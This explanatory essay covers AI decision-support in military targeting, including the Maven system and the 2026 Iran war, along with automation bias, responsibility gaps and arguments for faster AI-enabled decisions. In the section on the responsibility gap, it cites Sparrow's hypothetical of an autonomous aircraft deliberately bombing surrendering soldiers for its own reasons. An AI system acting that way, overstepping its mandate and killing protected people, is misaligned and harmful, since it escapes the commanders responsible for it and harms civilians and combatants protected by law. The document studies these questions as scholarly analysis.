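# Over-reliance on AI in military decisions and the principle of human responsibility

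## How AI enters military decisions

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) decision-support systems, which sort intelligence, analyse data and give commanders assessments, target proposals or courses of action that they may accept or reject. The United States used such systems on a large scale in its 2026 war against Iran, Israel has used them in Gaza, and Ukraine uses them against Russia. Commanders who rely on them too heavily may act on errors that nobody has caught. This risk strains the old military principle that people decide to use force and are responsible for the results.

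*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision-support software to the 1970s, when it ran on elaborate decision trees. Machine learning has since replaced many hand-written rules with patterns that software extracts from large amounts of data. Current systems can recognise a tank in a video feed or search intercepted phone calls, and developers advertise large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as able to write the briefing afterwards. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) sorts the functions by what the user receives: a description (these are vehicles), a forecast (they will move north) or a recommendation (strike them tonight, with this weapon). Most of this happens well before anyone fires. *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), which the International Committee of the Red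 Cross (ICRC) published on its blog, locates current use in planning, targeting and judging the effects of attacks.

### From sensor to strike

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a manual of US targeting doctrine, describes a cycle of six phases. The commander sets objectives, staff develop and rank targets, planners match weapons to them, the commander decides and assigns forces, units carry out the mission, and analysts assess the result. The phases may overlap or run out of order.

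Suppose a satellite photographs vehicles under netting beside a warehouse. The table follows that image through a simplified version of the cycle. The AI steps are based on a scenario that Rosen and Anderson-Samways wrote for US policymakers in *AI Decision Support Systems*.

| Stage | What happens | Where a person can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A satellite photographs the site. | Intelligence staff choose what to photograph and can order a second look. |
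| Database | The image joins older records in a target folder, the file that a command keeps on a possible target. | Analysts can correct, date or delete old entries. |
| AI analysis | Software marks the vehicles, compares the image with intercepted messages and social media posts, and puts the site on a ranked list with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm. | An analyst can open the original image, reject the match, or search for things that the software did not mark. |
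| Staff assessment | Targeting staff establish what the site does for the enemy. They vet the intelligence and validate the target against the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's aims. | Any reviewer can send the target back. A military lawyer advises. |
| Commander's approval | The commander, or an officer with delegated authority, approves the target and assigns a force. | The commander can refuse, wait or ask for other options. |
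| Action and assessment | A unit carries out the strike and analysts judge the damage. | The unit can halt if the scene differs from the plan. Analysts can report an error and correct the database. |

An old database entry can go uncorrected through every later stage. This apparently happened before the US missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, according to preliminary findings relayed by Military Times.

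The table shows deliberate targeting, in which staff prepare a target in advance. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear, or become available, during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period. The Joint Chiefs' doctrine applies the same general standards of diligence to both but accepts that staff may know less about a dynamic target when they attack it. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways' scenario, the target prepares to move, and an analyst asks the software for options that use only the aircraft and weapons already nearby. The new option has a larger blast radius, so the commander and the military lawyer must weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added danger to civilians, which the software also estimates.

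Some writers object to treating the commander's approval as the moment of decision. An article in E-International Relations (2022) describes decisions as outputs of a process and compares AI to an ingredient that alters a dish before anyone eats it. A commander can remove a site from the software's list but is not prompted to consider one that the software ranked too low to include.

Military staff also use AI to summarise documents. During the Iran war, specialists at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built a tool that collected State Department cables and summarised those likely to affect the command's work, such as news about access to foreign bases. Another tool summarised the previous 24 hours for the commander in about 15 seconds. A command official told the news site DefenseScoop that this used to take four to five hours of staff time, according to The Vanguard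 USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*. Staff can still open the underlying records, but most of the time saved is time they used to spend reading them.

### The Maven Smart System

The best-known system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, the US military's platform for combining intelligence and managing targets. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to label drone imagery automatically. Google, the first technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir then built the present platform. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that Maven draws on more than 150 sources, including satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals. On the user's screen, yellow boxes mark possible targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike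 zones. Maven also proposes which aircraft or munition to use against each target. Military Times adds that Anthropic's language model Claude ranked targets inside Maven and drafted legal justifications for strikes.

Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official whose conference remarks were reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Another official said at the same conference that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran war, or about 340 a day. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, including the reserves. Maven also processes about 6 million pages of text a day, according to officials' figures in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). NATO acquired a version in 2025. *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven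 to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reports that Poland signed a contract in November 2026.

Beyond Maven, US military staff can use commercial AI models through a general portal, GenAI.mil, which had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Much AI-assisted staff work may therefore never pass through a targeting system.

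Much of the enthusiasm for Maven comes from a comparison between a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in a US Army exercise and one of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice, developed its version of the system in the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Soldiers practised finding possible targets, filtering out unlawful ones, ranking the rest and assigning them to firing units, first in simulation and later with live rounds against practice targets. Probasco (2024) interviewed participants and watched one of the exercises for *Building the Tech Coalition*. She reports that the smaller cell matched the performance of the larger one, which handled urgent targets and had a reputation as the most efficient in US military history.

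These figures compare exercises with a real war, and they measure efficiency, not how many of the chosen targets were correct. The count of 20 also covers only the people in the cell. At least 21 companies helped develop the software they used, and developers were on hand to improve an algorithm when soldiers noticed that changing weather had degraded it. Pentagon data from 2024 or earlier, cited by Military Times, put Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at about 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Even so, the difference in staff is about a hundredfold, and it would still be large if these figures considerably overstate it.

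Army leaders also described a goal of having firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. If a cell of 20 people split these decisions evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It need not contain AI; some definitions include landmines. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons from decision-support systems by how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks the civilian unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Safeguards for decision support therefore depend on whether users can challenge, correct or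 disregard the output. US policy also treats the two differently, since Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, does not cover decision support.

Officials usually describe the human role in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, an action goes ahead only after a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can step in once the system is running, as when a weapon loses its communications link and keeps searching for targets.

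The same weapon can have a human "in the loop" or "on the loop", depending on its setting. In the manual mode of the US Patriot air-defence missile, the operator is in the loop and decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages by itself, and an operator who supervises it and can interrupt it is on the loop. These labels describe who can permit or stop an action, but not how much that person knows about the target.

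### From a low-level report to a strategic judgement

Military writers classify decisions by level. Tactical decisions concern a single engagement, such as whether to strike vehicles near a warehouse. Operational decisions arrange many engagements into a campaign, including where to send forces, which supply lines to cut, and in what order. Strategic judgements are decisions on whether to start, widen, limit or end the use of force, and the assessments behind those decisions. The most serious example is the resort to force, a state's decision to begin using military force against another state.

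AI suits some military decisions better than others. *AI for Military Decision Making*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. Software can calculate where a missile will land, but there is no comparable model for predicting what an enemy government will do next, and data on real wars is scarce. Predictions about people become more important at higher levels of decision-making. Blanchard and Bruun judged in 2025 that using AI to set the overall aims of targeting was still more an aspiration than a reality, though they noted that AI in wargames could shape those aims indirectly.

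AI can also influence strategic judgements less visibly, through lower-level reports. In a hypothetical case, software labels six trucks in a photograph of a border area as missile launchers. An analyst under pressure accepts the label and reports "possible launchers". At headquarters, a language model condenses forty such reports into a paragraph and drops the word "possible". National intelligence staff combine the paragraph with an ambiguous intercepted message and conclude that an attack is likely. The head of government hears a one-sentence summary and puts forces on alert, which the other side interprets as preparation for war. People approve every step, but none of them sees both the photograph and the decision it supported. The defence against this is a provenance record, which shows where each piece of information came from and what was done to it, but it helps only if it is passed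 up with the summary.

The example is invented, but analysts take the danger seriously. In a separate study, CSET warns that insecure or badly trained AI could feed false information into decisions and cause unintended escalation. Military planning can further shorten the path from false information to action. US commanders prepare "decision points", moments in an operation when they expect to make a choice, and list in advance which events call for which response. If software judges whether the event has occurred, a mistaken reading can set off a response that the commander had already partly decided on.

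### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output more than its accuracy warrants. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when the software labels a bus as a missile carrier and the analyst approves it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software gave no alert, as when families have moved into a building beside a targeted warehouse and nobody checks. Omissions are harder to notice afterwards because they leave no bad recommendation on record.

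A person is biased toward a tool when they trust it more than its record justifies, or in conditions where that record does not apply. Following advice that turns out to be wrong does not by itself prove bias, because even someone who reasonably trusts a tool with an excellent record will sometimes be wrong.

People also sometimes reject automated advice even when it is right or known to be reliable, a tendency called algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own mistaken judgement. Training crews only to distrust their software would make this kind of error more likely.

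### Responsibility and accountability

Responsibility for a strike that goes wrong can be causal, moral, legal or political. If an analyst leaves an old entry in a database, a commander relies on it, and a strike kills civilians, causal responsibility belongs to everyone and everything that contributed to the deaths, including the software. Moral responsibility means deserving blame, which depends on what people knew and could have done. An analyst with 10,000 entries and no time to check them may deserve little blame. Legal responsibility requires a breach of a rule, and a state can bear it even if no individual has committed a crime. Political responsibility lies with the ministers and legislators who chose the system, paid for it or cut the staff who checked it.

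Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and bear the consequences for it. It is distinct from blame, since a commander who is to blame may never face an inquiry, and a minister may have to resign over someone else's mistake. Some philosophers and lawyers fear a responsibility gap, in which harm occurs and nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. The law does not transfer responsibility to the machine. In a submission to the United Nations, the ICRC stressed that the people who use a system must comply with the law and remain accountable for judging whether an attack is lawful.

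### Three views of the human role

The main sides in the debate usually accept that a person makes the final decision. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve targets, according to a Reuters report in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). The sides disagree over what the human decision has to involve.

The ICRC and officers such as Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director of US Central Command, hold that human judgement must govern the use of force and that people must answer for it. Pentagon leaders such as Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg hold that AI helps commanders decide better and faster than their adversaries. In March 2026, Feinberg called for AI-enabled decision-making to become the "cornerstone" of US strategy. Critics including Rosen and Anderson-Samways reply that human approval is worth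 little unless the person has the time, information and mental capacity to question the software's output. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) makes the same argument.

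## The case for human decision and human responsibility

Defenders of human decision insist that someone with authority over the use of force must make the strategic judgement, understand what it rests on and answer for it afterwards, even if AI reads faster than any staff and makes fewer mistakes than a tired officer. Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* gives a strict military version of this view, in which commanders can delegate the execution of tasks to subordinates, automated systems or decision-support tools but keep the responsibility. Filler's example is a US Navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when her ship has a negligent collision. The Navy still removes her from command, because she had a duty to build a crew that could act responsibly without her. More capable tools add to that duty, since the commander must learn their limits and define her intentions more precisely.

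Officials use similar language. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," said Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign against Iran, according to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* Filler notes that China affirmed in a paper for United Nations talks on conventional weapons that responsibility for military AI must stay with humans. *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems* (2025) cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Blueprint from the REAIM summits on military AI, which refers to "appropriate levels of human control".

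The appropriate level of human control depends on what the human is there to do. Davidovic (2023) writes in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* that most calls for human control do not specify its purpose. She lists five possible purposes (safety, responsibility, dignity, democratic consent and trust in institutions) and argues that they require different people at different points in a system's life. Four justifications bear most directly on strategic judgement: a person can catch errors, give reasons and answer for them, make a decision legitimate, or show restraint.

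### Catching errors

A person may notice a mistake before anyone acts on it. Davidovic gives the example of a drone attack on a man whom an algorithm has classified as a combatant, although he is carrying a carpet, not a rocket launcher. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a legal study of human oversight, distinguishes correcting plain errors from correcting bias and from adjusting to an unusual situation. Filler describes a case of the last kind, in which an algorithm trained on cities learns to flag certain behaviour as hostile, and a force then uses it in the countryside, where the same behaviour is ordinary. The software works as designed, so only someone who knows the place will see the problem.

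To catch errors, the reviewer needs some information besides the software's output, knowledge of when the software tends to fail, time to check, and the power to stop the action. Having a person present is not enough. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* argues that people are not in control if they lack the information or options to influence the process, or cannot respond properly under the circumstances. However, the reviewer does not need a full account of how the model works. Davidovic thinks that for some users it is enough to know when not to trust it.

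The safety justification depends on test results. Safety is a reason to keep a person in the process if the person and the machine together do better than the machine alone, but a reason to move the person to another point in the process or take them out if they make the results worse. A government that defended human approval on safety grounds alone would have to give it up once the software became good enough.

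### Giving reasons and answering for them

A human decision-maker also makes accountability possible. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argues that the relatives of people killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were.

Filler distinguishes accountability from traceability, which is the ability to reconstruct how a system reached an output. A good computer log provides only traceability. AI may well improve traceability, because software can record which information it used and which options it rejected, while people deciding under stress leave a poor record. An inquiry can use the software's record as evidence about the commander's conduct, but it still needs a commander to question.

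The person held responsible for an action must have had a real choice and enough understanding to form a justified belief that the action was right. They must also be able to defend that belief in their own words. Saying "the system gave it 92 percent" is not enough, because it only describes the system's output. The responsible person need not be the last one involved in the decision. Davidovic points out that an institution concerned with responsibility has some choice about where to place the human, and could divide responsibility among developers, buyers and the officers who deploy the system, so long as everyone knows the division beforehand.

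### Making the decision legitimate

Citizens of a democracy authorize particular people, not a model or its supplier, to take the country to war, and they can question those people and vote them out. In *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, Erskine's collection of policy briefs for the Australian government, Baggiarini warns against letting technical transparency displace social and political transparency. A government could publish every detail of its warning software without telling the public why it chose to fight.

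For this purpose, the decision-maker must hold office lawfully, must have actually made the choice, and must be able to give public reasons that opponents can dispute. A prime minister can do all this without being able to audit code, provided that someone trustworthy can, but there is a risk that nobody can. Erskine and Davis, in the same collection, expect that states that build machine learning into decisions on war will be unable to audit some steps afterwards, and that rerouted information will break established lines of accountability.

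Davidovic adds, without endorsing this aim, that institutions sometimes want only the appearance of human control, because it reassures people. That appearance would be worth little in decisions on war. If a parliament discovered that its cabinet had merely read out a machine's assessment, it could fairly complain that nobody it had authorised had made the decision.

### Holding back

A person can wait, ask for another option or refuse. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov declined to report a false missile alarm as a confirmed attack. But designers can also program software to hold back, and people are often keen to attack, so a few admirable refusals are not enough to make the case for relying on human restraint.

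Erskine describes two risks that reliance on AI poses for the people who decide. Leaders may come to feel that the software shares or carries their responsibility, which she calls misplaced responsibility. They may also treat a statistical estimate as a settled answer about whether force is permissible, which she calls predicted permissibility. For example, a system might report an 85 percent chance that a neighbour will attack within three days. The figure does not explain why the neighbour is mobilising, yet a leader who might have hesitated over conflicting reports can now feel compelled by it. Filler fears the same effect and calls the algorithm a "synthetic scapegoat".

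To exercise restraint, a person needs time, alternatives and enough standing to refuse without being ruined for it. Technical knowledge matters less, since an officer may refuse for reasons that are not in the data, such as mercy or doubt about the purpose of the war. Renic, another contributor to Erskine's collection, recommends deliberately leaving slack in the process and running trials at different speeds to find the point at which people can no longer override the system.

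Advocates of autonomous systems reply that fear, fatigue, anger and revenge cause many atrocities, and that a well-designed machine would obey the law more consistently. Filler answers that consistency is not morality, and that a machine that feels no vengeance also cannot recognise mercy. That is true, but it does not show that people exercise restraint more often than they lose it. Filler also concedes that a commander who rejects a tightly constrained AI tool in favour of a familiar but less discriminating process accepts avoidable deaths for the sake of a clean conscience. The human capacity for restraint is a good reason to protect a commander's power to refuse, but the refusal may still be wrong.

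### One justification can hold where another fails

Accountability and legitimacy do not ensure that anyone catches an error. Filler's sleeping captain is accountable for a collision she was in no position to notice, and a legislature can follow proper procedure in authorising a war on the basis of false intelligence.

An experiment shows the opposite combination. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, participants saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out unsafe actions, leaving some participants with six choices and others with four, two or one. A correct action remained available in each of the first nine emergencies, but in the tenth every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure before answering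 questions about responsibility.

Participants with only one available action chose more accurately and faster than those with more options. They also felt less responsible for the crash, less knowledgeable and less connected to its cause. Accuracy and felt responsibility did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four and six options. Participants could always reject every option, but they did so in under 2 percent of decisions, probably because rejection could not save the drone.

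The people in this study were not trained operators, the AI was accurate by design, and feeling responsible is different from deserving blame. Even so, the result is evidence against expecting one arrangement to serve every purpose. Accuracy improved only when the AI had removed the human's choice, leaving the human with little to do but click. Faas and colleagues ask whether such a design should require human oversight at all. Crootof and colleagues argue more broadly that policymakers should regulate the whole system of people and machines instead of carelessly placing a human in it.

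### The argument from uncertainty

Another argument concerns war itself. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) builds on Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist who described war as an act of policy carried on amid friction and incomplete knowledge. Clausewitz thought commanders needed *coup d'œil*, a trained ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and as a whole. One part of the paper's argument is about unfamiliar situations and the other is about political aims, and the two parts have different strengths.

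Machine learning uses past data to interpret the present. Erskine and Davis warn that a state which relies on it may let old plans and actions shape its future ones too heavily. Past data can mislead because wars are rare, opponents change their methods, and some opponents stage events to look familiar. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat add a second danger, which they call algorithmic monoculture. If every headquarters uses similar models, all of them may miss the same surprise, whereas a varied group of officers is more likely to include someone who notices it.

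People also learn from the past, and many commanders have misread a new kind of war. The argument therefore supports human decision only if people recognise unfamiliar situations better than software does. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that they do, mainly from Clausewitz's theory, but even if this is true of present systems, better ones could narrow the difference. The argument also applies only to people with relevant knowledge. Davis, writing alone in Erskine's collection, therefore calls for "experts-in-the-loop", meaning senior officers and intelligence specialists with some technical training, and considers technicians by themselves inadequate for decisions on the resort to force.

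Better prediction would not settle which aims to pursue. Software might estimate that one plan will take a province with the loss of 4,000 lives and another will secure a ceasefire that leaves the enemy government in power. Choosing between them requires judging what the province, the lives and the enemy government's removal are worth. Filler makes the same point about proportionality, the legal requirement to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. Somebody has to judge what the loss of a religious site would mean to the people who worship there, even though an algorithm can calculate the blast damage.

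A ranking of targets needs weights for military value, risk and civilian harm, and whoever sets those weights makes a political decision, even if they don't do so openly. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat use the term "delegated infopolitik" for cases where engineers or contractors build a political or ethical choice into a system and the commander who uses it cannot see that anyone made a choice.

The argument about aims supports human authority over goals, limits and weights, but it does not show that a person must approve every target once elected leaders and commanders have set these. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* accepts that Western forces cannot keep their current form of oversight at machine speed, and urges allied governments to agree now on which judgements must remain human.

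Armed forces also cannot save human judgement for emergencies. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat stress that officers develop judgement by practising it, so a generation that mostly approved software's plans might be unable to plan for itself when the software failed. They propose that officers write out the reasoning behind their decisions, argue against AI recommendations in exercises, and keep methods that work without the system.

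### The responsibility gap

Accountability assumes that someone can fairly be held responsible. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that when machines learn, there may be no such person. On his account, a responsible person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine can meet these conditions because its instructions explain how it will behave, which transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. If someone uses a candle properly and it burns down the house, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

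A learning machine fits neither case, because its behaviour changes with experience. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. Neither the manufacturer nor the owner could predict what the lift would learn from the building's traffic. With neural networks, engineers cannot see directly what the machine has learned and can only test it and watch how it behaves. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or find a new way to deal with harm for which nobody can justly be blamed.

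Sparrow brought the problem to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, for reasons of its own, and asked whom a court should try:

- **The programmer** is at fault only if negligent. The manufacturer may have disclosed that the weapon could attack the wrong target, and a truly autonomous machine can make choices that its makers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do.
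- **The commanding officer** accepted a risk, as an officer does who fires artillery that may land off target. But the more the weapon really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer for its choice.
- **The machine** cannot be punished, because punishment requires a being that can suffer in a way people would find morally serious.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who have enough independence to escape their commanders' control but too little understanding to deserve punishment. He holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for its deaths. He accepts that an accident may leave nobody to blame, but considers a means of fighting unethical if it typically leaves nobody to blame. He concludes that using autonomous weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

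### Does the gap reach decision support?

Sparrow accepted that requiring a human to approve each use of lethal force would avoid the problem for a while. He expected this arrangement to break down as combat became too fast for people and enemies attacked the communications links to the weapons. He also saw that a version of the problem would remain even with human approval. His example was a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to mark other aircraft as friend or foe. If the pilot fires because a mark is wrong, it is unclear who is responsible for the judgement the pilot relied on.

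One of Matthias's examples is closer still: a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images, meant for places without an experienced pathologist. He notes that an expert could check every diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but anyone with such an expert would not need the program. Military software has a similar problem. Commands use Maven to process millions of pages a day because their staffs cannot read them, so requiring somebody to verify everything would remove much of the benefit.

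Matthias's argument applies better to decision support than Sparrow's does. Sparrow's depends on a machine that selects and attacks targets by itself, but with decision support a person still controls whether the attack happens. Matthias's depends on knowledge as well as control, and a commander who controls the strike may not know that the information behind it is false.

Suppose a commander approves an attack on a warehouse because software has wrongly matched it to an arms depot. If the original image was easy to open and there was time to look at it, the commander was careless and there is no gap in responsibility. If tests had shown that the software performs badly in snow, the blame lies with the commander for using it in snow, or with whoever withheld the results. The case is harder if the software had tested well in these conditions, nothing looked wrong, and a proper check would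 have taken longer than the situation allowed, because then perhaps nobody deserves blame.

The same thing could happen with a false report from a reliable scout. But a scout can explain what he saw and can be at fault. With software, investigators have to look for fault among the people who built it, tested it, bought it and supplied its data. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes the concern that sharing work between people and AI decision-support systems can obscure who is responsible. In most such cases, responsibility probably exists but is hard to trace. Cases in which nobody is at fault resemble the accidents that Sparrow tolerates, unless a force designs its process so that such cases become routine.

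### Commanders who choose to rely on AI

Filler considers it a fault to design the process that way. In this view, any accountability gap comes from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice, and trusting an algorithm without questioning it is ethically the same as ordering fire on an unverified report. Commanders who cannot explain when a system is reliable have not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it. Filler also holds developers responsible for foreseeable design flaws, operators for judging the context, and states for the laws and institutions around the system.

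*The Start Button Problem* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. It argues that because AI is not an agent, the last relevant will behind a harmful event belongs to the human who started the system. This establishes causal responsibility but not blame, since the same argument applies to someone who starts a well-tested machine with no reason to expect trouble. Filler's version is stronger because it bases blame on something the commander could have done better, such as learning the system's limits.

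The case for holding a commander responsible is weakest where the commander had little choice. An officer may be ordered to use a system, have no access to the supplier's test data and get an hour's training. Blaming that officer for an error that no reasonable person in the same position would have caught is the injustice that Matthias and Sparrow feared. Blaming an operator who had no practical power to intervene can be even more unjust.

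One answer is for someone to volunteer to take responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, which a person of sufficiently high standing would accept in advance for whatever autonomous machines do. Sienknecht, in Erskine's collection, suggests "proxy responsibility", supported by an oversight body of legal, technical, ethical and civil society experts that would advise those deciding whether to resort to force.

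Accepting responsibility in advance makes it much fairer to demand an explanation or a resignation from the volunteer, or to remove them from command, but it does not make them guilty of something they could not have known. Criminal responsibility usually requires more knowledge and control than such a volunteer has. The Navy's treatment of the sleeping captain is defensible partly because she loses her post and not her liberty. Filler's reply therefore shows that somebody can always be made to answer, but that person deserves blame only if the state gave them the training, test results and time they needed to know better.

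### What the people harmed are owed

These arguments do not cover an AI decision that is correct and that an official is willing to answer for. Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that such a decision would still fail to respect the person it affects. When a judge sends someone to prison for life, the defendant deserves a decision by a person who understands what the sentence means for that particular life and accepts the decision as their own. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. It expresses recognition respect, the respect that people are due simply as human moral agents. Software can produce the same sentence from statistics about similar people, but it cannot give that recognition, and an official who merely passes on the result does not give it either.

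Susienka writes about judges, doctors and citizens, who already have duties to one another, and leaves war out. A commander has no comparable duty of care towards an enemy soldier, so extending the argument to war needs another basis. Sparrow provides one by arguing that accepting responsibility for an enemy's death is the least respect we owe, and that without it we treat enemies "like vermin". Susienka's reasoning applies more directly to people on the commander's side. Political leaders who send soldiers to war have duties to them and to their fellow citizens, so the argument may be stronger for the decision to go to war than for a single strike.

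The main objection is that ordinary weapons already fail this test. A gunner who shells a position kilometres away knows nothing about the individuals there. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to a later article by Sparrow, argues that using autonomous weapons is no more disrespectful than using accepted ones, so disrespect cannot make them morally worse. Defenders of the dignity argument can respond by condemning some accepted weapons too. Sparrow does this with anti-personnel mines, since nobody who lays them decides who will die. Artillery is harder to condemn, because most people think its use can be lawful and just.

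A second objection comes from people who judge actions by their results. If AI advice led to fewer civilian deaths, they would ask why anyone should die to preserve the dignity of the procedure. Filler records this objection without claiming to refute it, and it is difficult to answer when a family has been killed that AI advice would have saved.

With decision support, a person approves the attack, which avoids the most direct version of the dignity complaint. Whether that approval carries moral weight depends on what the person does before giving it. Susienka doubts that it is enough for a human to sign off on an AI's conclusion. An officer with 72 seconds per decision, the pace implied by the US Army's goal, would have little time to consider whose lives were at stake.

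## The case for faster decisions with AI

Supporters of rapid adoption reply that careful review also carries risks, because the enemy keeps acting while a staff deliberates. In January, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued an AI strategy built on this idea. In it, Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and to treat military AI as a race in which "speed wins". One of the strategy's seven priority projects is to develop AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, to support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

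In a video on 11 March 2026, less than two weeks into the war with Iran, Admiral Cooper said that AI tools helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react" and did in seconds what used to take hours or even days (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, 2026). He promised in the same video that humans would always make the final decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of Pentagon technology, told senators in May that he was in a hurry because, without a dominant technological advantage, American troops "will pay the price in combat" (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities*, 2026).

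### The decision cycle

The reasoning goes back to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting (working out what the observations mean), deciding and acting. Each action changes the situation that the other side is trying to understand. If one side completes the cycle in two hours and the other in six, the slower side keeps issuing orders for a situation that no longer exists, such as sending a column to a bridge the enemy has already destroyed. As it loses radars and headquarters, it observes and decides even more slowly.

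A simplified example shows how delay can make a strike come too late. Suppose a missile crew needs 20 minutes to leave its shelter and fire, a drone spots it at once, and the nearest aircraft needs 7 minutes to attack. The staff has 13 minutes to identify the launcher and approve a strike. If analysts take 25 minutes to identify it and officers take 5 to review the strike, the crew will fire before the review begins. If software cuts identification to 2 minutes, the officers can double their review to 10 minutes and still stop the launch. The argument for speed is strongest when, as here, time saved on one step can be used for another. But once the staff can meet the deadline, cutting the review from 10 minutes to 1 would not save any more people from this missile.

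Cooper told reporters in April that pilots had destroyed Iranian launchers moments before the launchers would have fired at Americans and their partners, but he did not say whether AI had found them (Iran Watch, 2026, transcript, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*). There is more direct evidence that AI helped in the case of a tool that warned US aircraft of Iranian threats from the first day of the war. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force special operations, credited it with saving many aircraft (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*).

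Hegseth's strategy also aims to get new AI into use faster. He wants the military to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers", and created a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. In his words, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define "alignment", a term AI researchers use for how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend.

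The decision cycle gives weaker support to this kind of speed, because Boyd put most weight on orientation, and a side that misreads the situation only takes the wrong action sooner. Hegseth answers that troops find faults by using a system, and that developers should collect their feedback within days and correct the software faster than the enemy can adapt. This works for visible faults, such as a map that fails to load or an algorithm that loses track of vehicles in rain, but less well for a wrongly chosen building, since the force that bombed it may not learn for months, if ever, who was inside.

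### Why one side finds it hard to slow down

Suppose two rivals would both be safer if they agreed to give their officers an hour to review certain strikes. Each could still gain by cutting the review to ten minutes while the other kept its word, and each would fear that the other would do so. The agreement would be hard to sustain even if both governments wanted it, because neither could easily verify that the other was complying. Inspectors can count missiles in silos, but they can't easily find out how long a foreign officer spends reviewing a strike, and a government could change the practice overnight.

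Michael applies this reasoning to China, which he estimates is 6 to 12 months behind the United States in AI. At the Senate hearing he accused Chinese developers of copying American models cheaply and removing their safeguards, and he noted that the Communist Party can direct its AI industry to build what it wants. Senator Elissa Slotkin, who also wants to win the race, asked how a country that needs guardrails can beat one that has none. Michael replied that the United States must stay ahead in chips, power, innovation and capital. That would preserve the lead, but it leaves open how much of the lead a country should give up to be more cautious.

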